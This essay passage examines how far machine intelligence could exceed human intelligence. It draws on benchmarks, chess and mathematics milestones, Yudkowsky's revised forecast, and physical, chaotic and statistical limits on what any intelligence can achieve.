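The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, likewise objects that all computers are equivalent only if one ignores time and memory. He concludes that silicon minds will think differently from people, not necessarily better. Kelly considers "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. A squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years, and nobody has a scale that ranks a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus. Deutsch and Kelly both reject the idea of a scale of intelligence with higher and higher minds beyond Einstein, but for incompatible reasons. Deutsch thinks human minds are fully general, while Kelly thinks no mind is, and that human intelligence occupies one corner of a huge space of possible minds.

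The fact that intelligence has many dimensions doesn't by itself make the phrase meaningless, since one mind could still be ahead on all of them. Kelly therefore also relies on the engineering claim that improving one ability means giving up some of another. He says that after two hundred years of industry, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, and he expects the same to hold for thinking.

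AI models now provide some evidence on this. A Google DeepMind team led by Oran Kelly tested 18 of them on 544 questions that people find easy (*Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The team kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong at least once, so the exam concentrates on known weak spots. The questions come in families of four close variants. Under the strictest rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four variants correctly four times each.

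The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of the families on average under the strict rule. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks this down further, attributing 31% of wrong answers to misjudged positions, directions and paths, and 23% to miscounted objects.

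It would be easy to conclude that the best AI fails where any person succeeds. But people make mistakes on these questions too. Human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, which is lower than any of the five leading models. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 97.8%. If its mistakes had fallen at random, its chance of getting all sixteen answers in a family right would have been

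0.978^16 ≈ 70%.

It passed 92.4% of the families, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few of them. That suggests lasting blind spots more than occasional lapses. The human figure comes from single attempts, so it doesn't show how people would do under the strict rule. Someone who was right 90.8% of the time and made mistakes at random would pass only about 21% of the families, though people's mistakes probably cluster as well.

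Some of the models' blind spots are large. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of basic visual skills, their accuracy at counting ranged from 4.6% to 27.5%. On 61.8% of the counting questions, all eight models failed in all three runs. *TuringSpace* (2026), which tests models on interactive visual puzzles, attributes 57.1% of failures to perception, most often to misjudged depth. Yet GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than people on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3, a test of how efficiently AI learns to handle unfamiliar environments. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the model's headline score of 99.9% depended on special software around it, and fell to 62.7% with the standard setup.

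So far, AI has the uneven profile that Kevin Kelly predicted, but the evidence for the trade-offs he described between abilities is much weaker. In *HumanSightBench*, models with better overall scores were sometimes worse at particular skills, as he would expect. But in *TuringSpace*, GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153, and perception errors made up 39 of the 56 extra failures. GPT-6 Astra was ahead mainly because it was better at perception, the weakest skill for both models. If weak abilities improve along with strong ones, a single system could eventually be ahead on every dimension that people care about.

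### Civilisation as the unit of comparison

Deutsch and Kevin Kelly mostly compare a machine with an individual mind, but people rarely think alone. Someone who grew up without language, schools or tools would be unlikely to rediscover even arithmetic. Much of the gap between modern people and chimpanzees is knowledge that earlier generations worked out and passed on. On this view, humanity already contains superintelligences of a sort, such as science, governments and large companies, which do things that none of their members could do alone. A person who doesn't know chemistry can rely on a colleague who does. If so, an AI should be compared with all of humanity, including its libraries and computers, rather than with a single genius such as Einstein.

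This comparison makes the scale-gap claim harder to establish, because a machine far beyond any individual might be only slightly ahead of civilisation, or still behind it. The DeepMind definition of superintelligence partly makes this comparison, since it refers to tens of thousands of experts working for ten years.

Deutsch's case is also stronger for a civilisation than for one person. The ten-billion-word proof that would take one reader 240 years would take 10,000 readers about nine days, with each reading only a ten-thousandth of it. A civilisation could check such a proof without anyone understanding the whole, much as nobody knows every detail of how to make an airliner. The claim that "people can understand anything" is much easier to believe if it means only that humanity can get the right answer, but that is much further from what most people mean by understanding.

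Copies of an AI could also form their own civilisation and communicate far faster than humans do through speech and writing. They could learn from what humans have already written, so they wouldn't have to start from stone tools.

Deutsch would regard machines that can really think as people and would want them to be full members of human civilisation. He calls it a fallacy to worry that they could run on ever better hardware, because the same technology will speed up human thought. His argument depends on whether that technology works for living brains and how soon people get it. Patel doubted that human memory and speed would be easy to expand. If a machine thought 10,000 times faster than a person, and people took a year to catch up, the machine would by then have had the equivalent of 10,000 years to think.

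## How long AI has taken to pass from the weakest to the strongest humans

Yudkowsky's diagram suggests two predictions. It places the village idiot and Einstein side by side, so an AI that reaches the village idiot's level should need little more time or effort to reach Einstein's. The line also extends far to the right of Einstein, so an AI that reaches his level should still have most of the scale ahead of it. People use the scale-gap claim to mean either prediction or both.

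The history of AI tests the first prediction quite directly, since machines have gone from beginner to champion at many tasks, but it provides much less evidence about the second. How long a machine takes to go from weak to strong human performance depends on the methods, computers and money that people put into the work. How far a machine could surpass the best human depends on the task and on what physics allows. The best human could therefore be just below the limit or far short of it, whether machines took a long or short time to reach that level.

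### Crossing times for games and images

AI Impacts measured how long machines took, on several tasks, to go from first matching a human beginner to matching or overtaking the best people. For chess, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts in 1957, when the first complete chess program had an Elo rating of about 800, roughly a beginner's level. Elo ratings measure a player's strength from results against other players. The paper puts the end of the crossing in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating before or since. It doesn't use 1997, when Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, because winning one match doesn't make a computer the stronger player overall.

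| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years | Main weakness of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 | The 1957 rating comes from a graph with no stated source |
| English draughts (checkers) | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 | Accounts of the early programs conflict |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 | Early programs rarely met people in tournaments, so their level is a guess |
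| StarCraft, a video game | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 | The first date rests on private conversations, and the last opponent was a strong professional, not the best |
| Diagnosing diabetic eye disease | none | expert level | about 10 | The first systems were already close to expert level |
| Naming pictures (ImageNet) | 2012 | 2015 | 3 | Five volunteers and one trained annotator represent all of humanity |

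The starting dates, when AI first matched the weakest humans, are the least reliable part of these estimates. For draughts, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) judges a 1956 program partly by a report that IBM's share price rose fifteen points after shareholders saw the program play. Other tasks have no starting date because developers compared their programs only with experts, according to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

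Some of the dates when AI passed the strongest humans also have to be inferred. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, in a match of only three games. By October a new version could beat the May version in 89 games out of 100. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, reasons that if the May version could win more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, the October version would win more than half. In StarCraft the date depends on the rules. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, notes that the AI compares less well with people if it isn't allowed to give commands faster than they can.

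The two shortest times in the table cover very different parts of the human range. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, automated diagnosis started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, AI covered a wider part of the range in three years. The test allows five guesses per picture, and the volunteers in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) got between 74% and 89% right, with a median of 81%. AlexNet passed that median in 2012, and by 2015 a newer system got 95.5% right, against 94.9% for the better of two trained annotators. Even measured from the weakest volunteer, the crossing took less than five years, because the best system of 2010 got only 71.8% right.

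Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, disputes that AI had overtaken people. People easily recognise a dog but may not know the name of its breed, and ImageNet counts that as an error. Karlsson cites a later study that accepted several labels for a picture and separated living things from objects. In that study, median human accuracy was 99% and the best AI's was 95%. The three-year crossing may therefore be partly a result of the number of dog breeds in the test.

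Despite these problems, AI clearly took decades to pass from the weakest to the strongest human players at the board games, and an error of a few years in either date wouldn't change that. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, concluded that general AI would probably also take some time to progress from doing minimum-wage work to doing AI research. If an AI combines many skills and each improves gradually, its overall ability is unlikely to jump.

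Grace also saw that board games could mislead, because an AI that gained as much from extra hardware as brains perhaps do could cross the human range much sooner than chess programs did. Doubling a chess program's hardware adds only about 30 to 60 Elo points. From the correlation between people's brain size and their intelligence, Grace very roughly estimated that doubling a brain's size would add 300. The highest human rating ever, 2882, is 2,082 points above a beginner's 800. Covering that range takes between 35 and 69 doublings at 30 to 60 points each, but only seven at 300. The figure of 300 depends on several weak steps, including an unexplained estimate of how much intelligence helps at chess.

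### How far chess engines have gone beyond people

Chess engines kept improving after 2006, so they also provide evidence about the room above the best human. The Elo system turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as one point and a draw as half:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. Magnus Carlsen holds the human record of 2882. In July 2020 the best engine on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list stood at 3558, a difference of 676 points. Carlsen at his peak could therefore expect

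1 / (1 + 10^(676/400)) ≈ 0.02,

or about 2%. That is two points from a hundred games, which could mean four draws and 96 losses.

Carlsen's rating has since fallen to 2804 in December 2026, his lowest since November 2010, though he is still first among humans, according to ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026). The Swedish list, *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-12* (2022), rated its top engine at 3575, one point ahead of Stockfish 15. Carlsen could now expect to score about 1.2% of the points against that top engine.

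Engines have improved since 2022, but it is hard to say by how much on a human scale, because an Elo rating describes results within one pool of players and the best engines hardly ever play people on equal terms. Pohl (2026), who runs long matches between engines, rates Stockfish 19 at 3905 and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, because engine ratings no longer correspond to human ones. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another. The two lists cover different variants of chess with shuffled starting positions. If these were human ratings, Carlsen's expected score against Stockfish 18 would be 0.06% by the first and 0.27% by the second.

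Chess engines do sometimes play people on unequal terms. In November 2025, a version of the engine Leela that specialises in handicap games played strong club players and masters in Jerusalem. It started 31 of the games without one of its rooks, which should normally lose the game against a good player. The humans had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at speed-chess pace, with up to twelve games running at once on a home computer. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that Leela won 18 of these games, drew 8 and lost 5. A player rated 2321 with both rooks would be expected to get the same result against these opponents, whose ratings averaged 2166. Many of them were young and probably better than their ratings. The project estimates that a fair match at these odds would need a human rated about 2400. If Leela gave up a knight instead,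 a fair match would need a strong grandmaster.

So it is possible to play chess much better than humans do, but Elo points don't measure how much more intelligence that takes. A player rated 1000 has the same expected score against one rated 800 as a player rated 2800 has against one rated 2600, about 76%, but nobody knows whether the two 200-point gains require the same improvement in thinking. Elo also compresses the top of the scale if perfect play by both sides leads to a draw, because an excellent player can then draw against a perfect one. Pohl starts his test games from positions that favor White to make draws less common, and 63% of 39,000 games were still drawn.

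Computers have reached the limit of skill in draughts. In 1994 the program Chinook drew six games with Marion Tinsley, the best human player in history, before illness forced him to withdraw. In 2007 researchers proved that either side can guarantee a draw from the starting position. A superintelligence might beat average players more often than existing programs do, but it could never force a win against someone who makes no mistakes. AI took decades to pass from the weakest to the strongest humans in both draughts and chess, but chess left much more room for improvement beyond the best humans, so the time taken did not indicate how far AI could surpass them.

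### From school mathematics to the Riemann hypothesis

Game programs can do only one thing. Mathematics is a better test of general AI models because it ranges from sums for small children to problems no one has solved.

In 2021 Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published MATH, a collection of problems from school competitions. A computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics scored about 40% on it, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The best language model they tested scored 6.9%. Google's Minerva reached 50% in June 2022, and OpenAI's o1 reached about 95% on a sample of the problems in September 2024. AI therefore went from the student's level to the medallist's in a little over two years, although one person's score is weak evidence for either level.

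The Olympiad itself is harder because contestants must write full proofs. Google DeepMind's systems reached the silver-medal standard in 2024. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each reached the gold-medal standard by solving five of the six problems.

In the same month, the research group Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, and the best model solved about 5% of them. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro later solved six of the 48 problems, or 13%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026 and solved the last problem that had defeated every earlier AI. Epoch then declared the test saturated.

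OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 problems and their solutions, which could give its models an unfair advantage. But over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved five of the 20 problems that Epoch withheld from OpenAI and only three of the 28 that OpenAI could see. The rise from 5% to 97.6% took fourteen months, but it covers only the upper end of the human range, because most people couldn't solve any of these problems.

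AI also began to settle questions that no human had answered. According to *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), an OpenAI system disproved the unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, in May 2026, and in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem in algebra, found with Anthropic's Claude. OpenAI followed with ten more results in August and the Navier–Stokes result in September. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, guiding the approach until the AI outpaced him near the end. The community that maintains the proof-checking language Lean certified the proof the next day.

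The amount of computing behind these results varied widely. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all ten August solutions took about $2,000 of computing at its prices for an earlier model. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Claims Solution To "Millennium Prize Math Problem" In Just 88 Hours* (2026) reports that the Navier–Stokes result took 88 hours and as many as 10,000 AI agents. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens of output, and human researchers carried ideas between groups of agents.

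Companies rarely publish the problems their models failed to solve, so a list of famous successes can make AI look stronger than it is. To avoid this, Adamczewski and Bloom chose 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős and gave five AIs the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems (3%), and the other four AIs solved none. In mathematics, then, it was possible to surpass the best humans, and AI has done so on some problems, but neither humans nor AI have solved most of these 68.

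### What Yudkowsky conceded in 2025

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of the last few years was that the diagram's tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, partly out of "youthful idealism". But he said it still made up only about five years, or less than 7%, of AI's 75-year journey. He thought AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He added that he had won the one clear bet his peers had offered him on the subject. This was apparently his bet with the AI researcher Paul Christiano about how soon AI would win gold at the Olympiad.

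The exchange confused some readers, because the 2008 essay seemed to be about how large differences in intelligence can be, not how long AI takes to cover them. One critic who had welcomed the concession reread the essay and withdrew the criticism. Yudkowsky replied that this was unnecessary. He said he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and had not been talking about how vast the space above Einstein is.

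This is a real concession, because he had earlier expected an AI's abilities to shoot up at some point within weeks or hours, not years or decades. In mathematics, language models passed the reluctant PhD student in mid-2022, and Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis about four and a half years later. Many adults would score below that student, so going from the weakest to the strongest humans took longer, perhaps five or six years. That is far longer than he had forecast, but only about a tenth of the time chess took.

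The original forecast could still be defended, because Yudkowsky had in mind a system that improves itself, while people improved the models of 2022 to 2026, with growing help from AI. The record doesn't rule out that a system that improves without people would cross the human range faster. But it is consistent with Grace's warning that the similarity of human brains doesn't make that range easy to cross.

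### Why the crossing took years

One explanation for the years AI has spent in the human range is the way language models learn. They start by predicting text that people have written, which quickly brings them to roughly the level of the writers. But the internet contains much more ordinary writing than work of genius, so progress should slow down once a model needs examples of the best human thinking. If this is right, we can learn little about the human range itself from how long AI spent in it, and an AI that learned in another way might pass through it very fast.

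Progress in mathematics didn't show the slowdown that this explanation predicts. Tier 4 scores rose from 5% to 97.6%, although good human examples are rarest at that level, because developers had found another way to train models. ETV Bharat describes systems that learn to write proofs in Lean through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many approaches and training strengthens the ones that work. A computer can check each proof, so the model doesn't need an expert's example. Learning from human text probably explains why AI reached human level so quickly, but it didn't keep AI at that level in mathematics. It may still limit AI to human level in work that no computer can check, such as deciding which research question is worth asking.

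Another possibility is that AI models have used knowledge to make up for weaker reasoning. A model that reasons only moderately well can compete with experts because it has read far more than any of them. If performance rises more slowly with extra knowledge than with better reasoning, a model that relies on knowledge would take a long time to pass through the human range. One piece of evidence for this is that a person improves far more from playing a thousand games of chess or Go than an AI does. The comparison is a little unfair, because a computer can easily play millions of games against itself, so developers have had little reason to make it learn from fewer.

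The results of 2026 make it hard to believe that the models mostly rely on knowledge. Claude couldn't have remembered a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. It could have combined techniques from the literature, and Adamczewski and Bloom say it is often hard to judge how far a new proof does this. But human mathematicians also combine known techniques. GPT-6 Astra's success in the unfamiliar environments of ARC-AGI-3 also suggests that the models don't rely mostly on knowledge.

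It may simply be that the human range is wide. This fits the board games best. Chess engines crossed the range over half a century, and the early ones didn't learn from human text or have much knowledge to rely on. The much quicker crossings in mathematics and image recognition seem to count against it, but years are a poor measure of width when the resources behind AI grow so fast. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues estimate, the four and a half years between Minerva and the Riemann proof brought an increase by a factor of

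10^4.5 ≈ 30,000.

If AI needed anything like this 30,000-fold increase in effective computing power to get from the level of a reluctant student to the Riemann hypothesis, then it takes a lot of computing power to cross the human range in mathematics. In that case, AI crossed the range quickly only because its effective computing power grew so quickly. If that power had only doubled each year, the same increase would have taken about fifteen years. Better training methods, however, might have achieved the same progress with a smaller increase.

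## What extra intelligence can and cannot achieve

The chess engine Leela can start without a rook and still beat strong club players, so its extra skill is worth roughly a rook against them. It couldn't win if it started with only a king, because the rules of chess make that impossible. A commenter on the essay *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* similarly argues that even an infinite intelligence would lose at Go to an average player who began with enough extra stones. Intelligence can make up for some missing resources but not all, and how far it can do so differs from task to task. A machine could therefore be far more intelligent than people but achieve only a little more than they do at some tasks.

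In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor prefer to discuss power, the ability to change one's surroundings, rather than intelligence. They credit humanity's growing power to better knowledge and tools, not to changes in biology. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. Chess is an exception, since a human partner can hardly do better than let the engine choose every move, but they think few real-world tasks are like chess. Mathematics may be becoming more like chess, if Alpöge's experience of Claude outpacing him on the Riemann hypothesis is typical.

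### Six limits on any intelligence

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that even a superintelligence would face.

| Limit | What it restricts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | The speed of signals and computation, the energy that computation needs, and the information that fits in a given space | No message can travel faster than light |
| Real time | Experiments that no computer can simulate accurately enough | A five-year study of ageing takes five years |
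| Manipulating matter | What anyone can build, and how fast | A new chip factory needs materials, energy and time |
| Missing or imprecise observations | What anyone can predict or control | Nobody knows how a patient would have done on a different drug |
| Complexity | Problems where the work grows too fast with size | Finding the very shortest route through thousands of cities |
| Logic | Questions that no general method can answer | Whether any given program will eventually stop |

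Most physical limits on computation are very distant. Bremermann's limit, the top of Freitas's scale, is far beyond what neurons can do. The speed of light would matter sooner. A message needs at least 0.067 seconds to travel halfway round the Earth, which would feel like more than 18 hours to a mind running a million times faster than a human.

The time that real-world steps take could be a tighter constraint than either. Another commenter in the pinball discussion, impressed by how much thought alone can achieve, points out that people can design an mRNA vaccine in two days, then take a year or more to test, manufacture and approve it. If a superintelligence designed the vaccine instantly, a process of about 367 days would still take 365. Any larger saving would have to come from the later stages, and a simulation can replace a test only if it is accurate enough. Genewein and colleagues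 suggest that living organisms, economies and the weather may be too complex to simulate that accurately.

They also say that it is hard to tell from the six limits whether a superintelligence could achieve specific feats such as curing ageing or simulating a full human brain. A living brain obeys all six limits and runs on 20 watts, so the limits don't rule out a machine that does what a brain does. But a digital copy might need far more computing than the original if it had to follow every molecule, and nobody knows how much detail is enough. Most experts assume that a computer could in principle simulate any physical process, but the physicist Roger Penrose has proposed that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that a computer couldn't simulate.

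### Looking further ahead

Extra computing power can achieve surprisingly little in planning. Suppose a planner has ten options at every step and checks every possible sequence of choices. Looking n steps ahead means checking 10^n sequences. With a million times more computing, it can check

10^n × 1,000,000 = 10^(n+6)

sequences, which is only six more steps. A planner that could see 12 steps ahead can now see 18. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective computing power that Genewein and colleagues estimate, it would gain one step a year.

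But they also point out that brute-force search fails in nearly every realistic problem, however much computing it gets, and that breakthroughs come from searching more efficiently. Suppose the planner learns to recognise the two most promising options at each step and ignores the other eight. With its original budget of 10^12 sequences, it could then look almost 40 steps ahead, because 2^40 is about 1.1 × 10^12. This gains nearly 28 steps, compared with six from the extra computing, as long as the planner never ignores the best option. Simon's chess player relied on the same kind of selective search. If intelligence includes good judgement about where to look, it can bring much larger returns than computing power does.

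Complexity theory, which studies how fast the work of solving a problem grows with its size, sets a firmer limit. For many important problems, including finding the shortest route through a list of cities, most computer scientists believe that no method can solve every large case in a reasonable time. If they are right, no superintelligence could either. *10 quick takes about AGI* explains that such results mainly concern methods that must work in every case. Someone planning deliveries has only one map to solve and can accept a route that is slightly too long. Genewein and colleagues agree that approximate solutions often need far less computing than the worst case. Some of these limits are also unproven conjectures. AI has already produced candidate refutations of one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns how quickly the work must grow for certain logic puzzles.

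*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay by the writer Gwern, adds that a small lead in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large advantage. A player who wins 55% of single games will win about 84% of 101-game matches and about 99.9% of 1,001-game matches. Even if steeply rising resource requirements kept an AI's lead over people small, that lead could have large effects in any contest that goes on long enough.

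### Prediction and control

In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until they change everything that happens next. Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, imagines a ball that bounces without friction between three round disks, each 2 centimetres in radius and at least 5 centimetres from the others. If the ball hits a disk slightly to one side of the expected spot, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error widens on the way to the next disk. It grows at least fivefold with every bounce. The number of bounces that anyone can predict is therefore at most

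N = log(D / d) / log 5,

where d is the error in the ball's starting position and D is the largest error that still leaves the forecast useful. Suppose D is 2 centimetres. If someone measures the starting position to within a tenth of a millimetre, the forecast lasts for 3.3 bounces. If they measure it to within the width of an atom, which is a million times more precise, it lasts for 11.9. Quantum mechanics then prevents any real improvement, because fixing the ball's position more exactly makes its velocity less certain.

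The weather is chaotic too. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, say that after about 10 days, detailed forecasts do worse than a guess based on the location's past climate. In any chaotic system, the length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the precision of the measurements, so a superintelligence with much better instruments might add a few days.

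Heninger's conclusion that chaos limits a pinball player's skill as well as prediction drew strong objections. Professional players rarely let the ball bounce around among the disks. They catch it with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to them. Heninger describes this strategy himself, but one commenter quotes Gwern's remark that professionals can play for days without losing a ball, so it is unclear how the 12-bounce limit restricts their skill. Someone who only cared about the score could also open the machine and reprogram it. Another commenter notes that quick control can make up for poor prediction. The hot plasma in a fusion reactor is extremely chaotic and would escape within milliseconds if fast but fairly simple systems didn't keep correcting it.

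*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that if chaos made planning impossible, it would have stopped humans too. People succeed because the world also contains many regularities. A superintelligence would gain little only if people had already found most of them, and nobody has shown that they have. This is a good argument against treating chaos as a general barrier to power. But control requires being in the right place with fast enough equipment, so limits on prediction still matter for things an agent can't reach.

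Chaos could also make a brain harder to simulate. Heninger and Johnson explain that an emulation would normally replace each neuron with a much simpler model. If neurons amplify tiny disturbances, no simple model may be good enough, and the simulation might have to include individual proteins or even atoms. They think this would make whole brain emulation on ordinary computers far harder, and perhaps impossible. But random noise affects the living brain too. A copy could diverge from what the original would have done and still behave like the same person, provided it had the same range of likely behavior. Heninger and Johnson accept that such imitation works for simple chaotic systems, but say it can fail when the range itself changes unpredictably. It is not known whether the brain as a whole behaves like that.

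### Observations that nobody made

Suppose a hospital wants to know how many of 1,000 patients recovered, but 300 of them never answered its letter. Of the 700 who did, 60%, or 420 people, had recovered. If none of the missing patients recovered, the true share is

420 / 1,000 = 42%,

and if all of them did, it is

(420 + 300) / 1,000 = 72%.

No analyst, however clever, can narrow this range using the replies alone, because its width always equals the share of people who didn't reply, here 30 percentage points. Writing to more patients won't narrow it either if 30% of them also fail to answer.

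Dominitz and Manski apply this calculation to an election poll from May 2024. Fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted responded, and 54.4% of those respondents supported Donald Trump. Without assumptions about the people who didn't respond, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%.

Analysts can get narrower answers by making assumptions. If the hospital assumes that the missing patients recovered exactly as often as the others, the overall recovery rate is 60%. If it assumes only that the missing patients' rate was within 10 percentage points of 60%, the overall rate is between 57% and 63%. Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less credible, which Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

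Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI in its current form will become better than people at finding credible assumptions. The machine learning methods they reviewed mostly assume that missing cases resemble the observed ones. They concede that some future AI might find an approach that no human can now imagine. Their criticism concerns methods that fill gaps in a fixed set of data, but an AI agent could collect new data. If it visited 150 of the missing patients and found that 60 had recovered, the range would shrink to between 48% and 63%.

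Some things are impossible to observe, though, such as what would have happened if a patient had taken another drug or a country had elected another government. *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a post by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that AI forecasters were significantly worse at "if this, then what?" questions when researchers tested them about a year earlier. To study cause and effect, the Forecasting Research Institute, which compares human and AI forecasters, is using the strategy game Freeciv. Unlike with history, researchers can reload a saved game, change exactly one thing and see what difference it makes.

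People who worry about an AI takeover have a good answer to all this. As one of the pinball commenters argues, an AI only has to outperform humans, not overcome the limits of physics. If both sides lack some piece of information, that may not help the humans. Reviving the dead is different because it doesn't depend on outperforming anyone. If the information that made up a person no longer exists anywhere, an AI can't recover it, even if it is better than humans at searching.

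### Skills that may be near their ceiling

On some tasks, people may already be close to the best possible performance. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. In both cases they think most of the remaining errors come from chance, which more intelligence cannot remove.

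A common way to score forecasts shows how this could happen. The score is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know, some event has a 30% chance. A perfect forecaster says 30% and can expect a score of

0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21.

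If an event has a 30% chance of happening, a perfect forecaster has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Someone who says 40% has an expected score of 0.22, only 0.01 worse, so it would take a great many questions to tell the two apart.

That tiny lead could still be worth a lot of money. If the event has a 30% chance of happening and a betting market prices it at 40%, a bet against it costs 60 cents and pays a dollar 70% of the time, for an average profit of about 17%. An AI can look for such bets in hundreds of markets a week. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that a developer at the forecasting company Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. In July, Alexander asked him whether he could do it again and reach $200 billion, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI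 Superforecasters Are Here*. The developer said no, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money.

Evidence on forecasting accuracy has changed quickly. In spring 2026, a team of ten professional forecasters still did better than the leading bots on a set of 99 questions, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026). By July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. However, the human predictions dated from 2024, so the institute had to estimate how those people would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the finding and says that AI hasn't matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, but its sample is small, and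 the company has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions.

The AIs had a clearer success in the summer's Metaculus Cup, an open forecasting tournament. In July, forecasters on Metaculus put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. A bot won on September 5, and other AIs came second and fifth. The tournament has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part.

The results so far fit Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because AI has matched the best humans without clearly passing them. Alexander disagrees with the two on much else but calls this prediction a great test case. If AI stops improving near the top human level, there may be something special about that level. If it keeps improving past it, people should expect the same in other skills. In July he expected the answer to start becoming clear within a year.

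There are some signs that it is possible to forecast better than the best humans do. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with Preseen, says that AI's main advantage is the amount of research it can do. For one question, Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. The system still has some flaws that should be easy to fix, such as being unable to read certain web pages. A 2015 study that Hindustan Times describes found that superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as regular forecasters could judge events 60 days away. Regular forecasters were therefore far below the limit of what is possible, and nobody has shown that superforecasters have reached it.

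### Mathematics and the economy in 2026

AI has gone well past the best humans on some mathematical problems, but with little visible effect on the economy. Soon after AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, the economist Noah Smith, who writes the blog Noahpinion, observed that most people still commute, work at a computer and collect a paycheck much as before. He added that AI hasn't significantly disrupted employment, and that productivity growth has been fairly robust but not exceptional.

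Slow adoption could explain this. Most of the famous results are only months old, and proving a theorem doesn't make a factory or a hospital more productive. The writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Smith quotes, blames governance and other sources of friction. Firms must also reorganise their work, which can take years, before they get much from a new technology.

Extra intelligence may instead bring diminishing returns. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, compares increasing intelligence to making a ball rounder. Once the ball is nearly round, further improvement hardly matters. He thinks people can get most of a machine's other advantages, such as perfect memory, by using tools. Clifford Sosin, another writer Smith quotes, describes reasoning as a way to fill the space between known facts. It works very well in mathematics and programming, where answers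 are relatively easy to check, but elsewhere only contact with reality supplies the new facts people need.

The contrast between mathematics and the economy fits both explanations because mathematics has neither problem. Mathematicians need no permits, customers or laboratories, so little stops them from using AI. The axioms also supply all the data, so only the difficulty of the problem limits what reasoning can do. Most of the economy has a lot of friction and many missing facts, and overall productivity growth can't be used to separate their effects.

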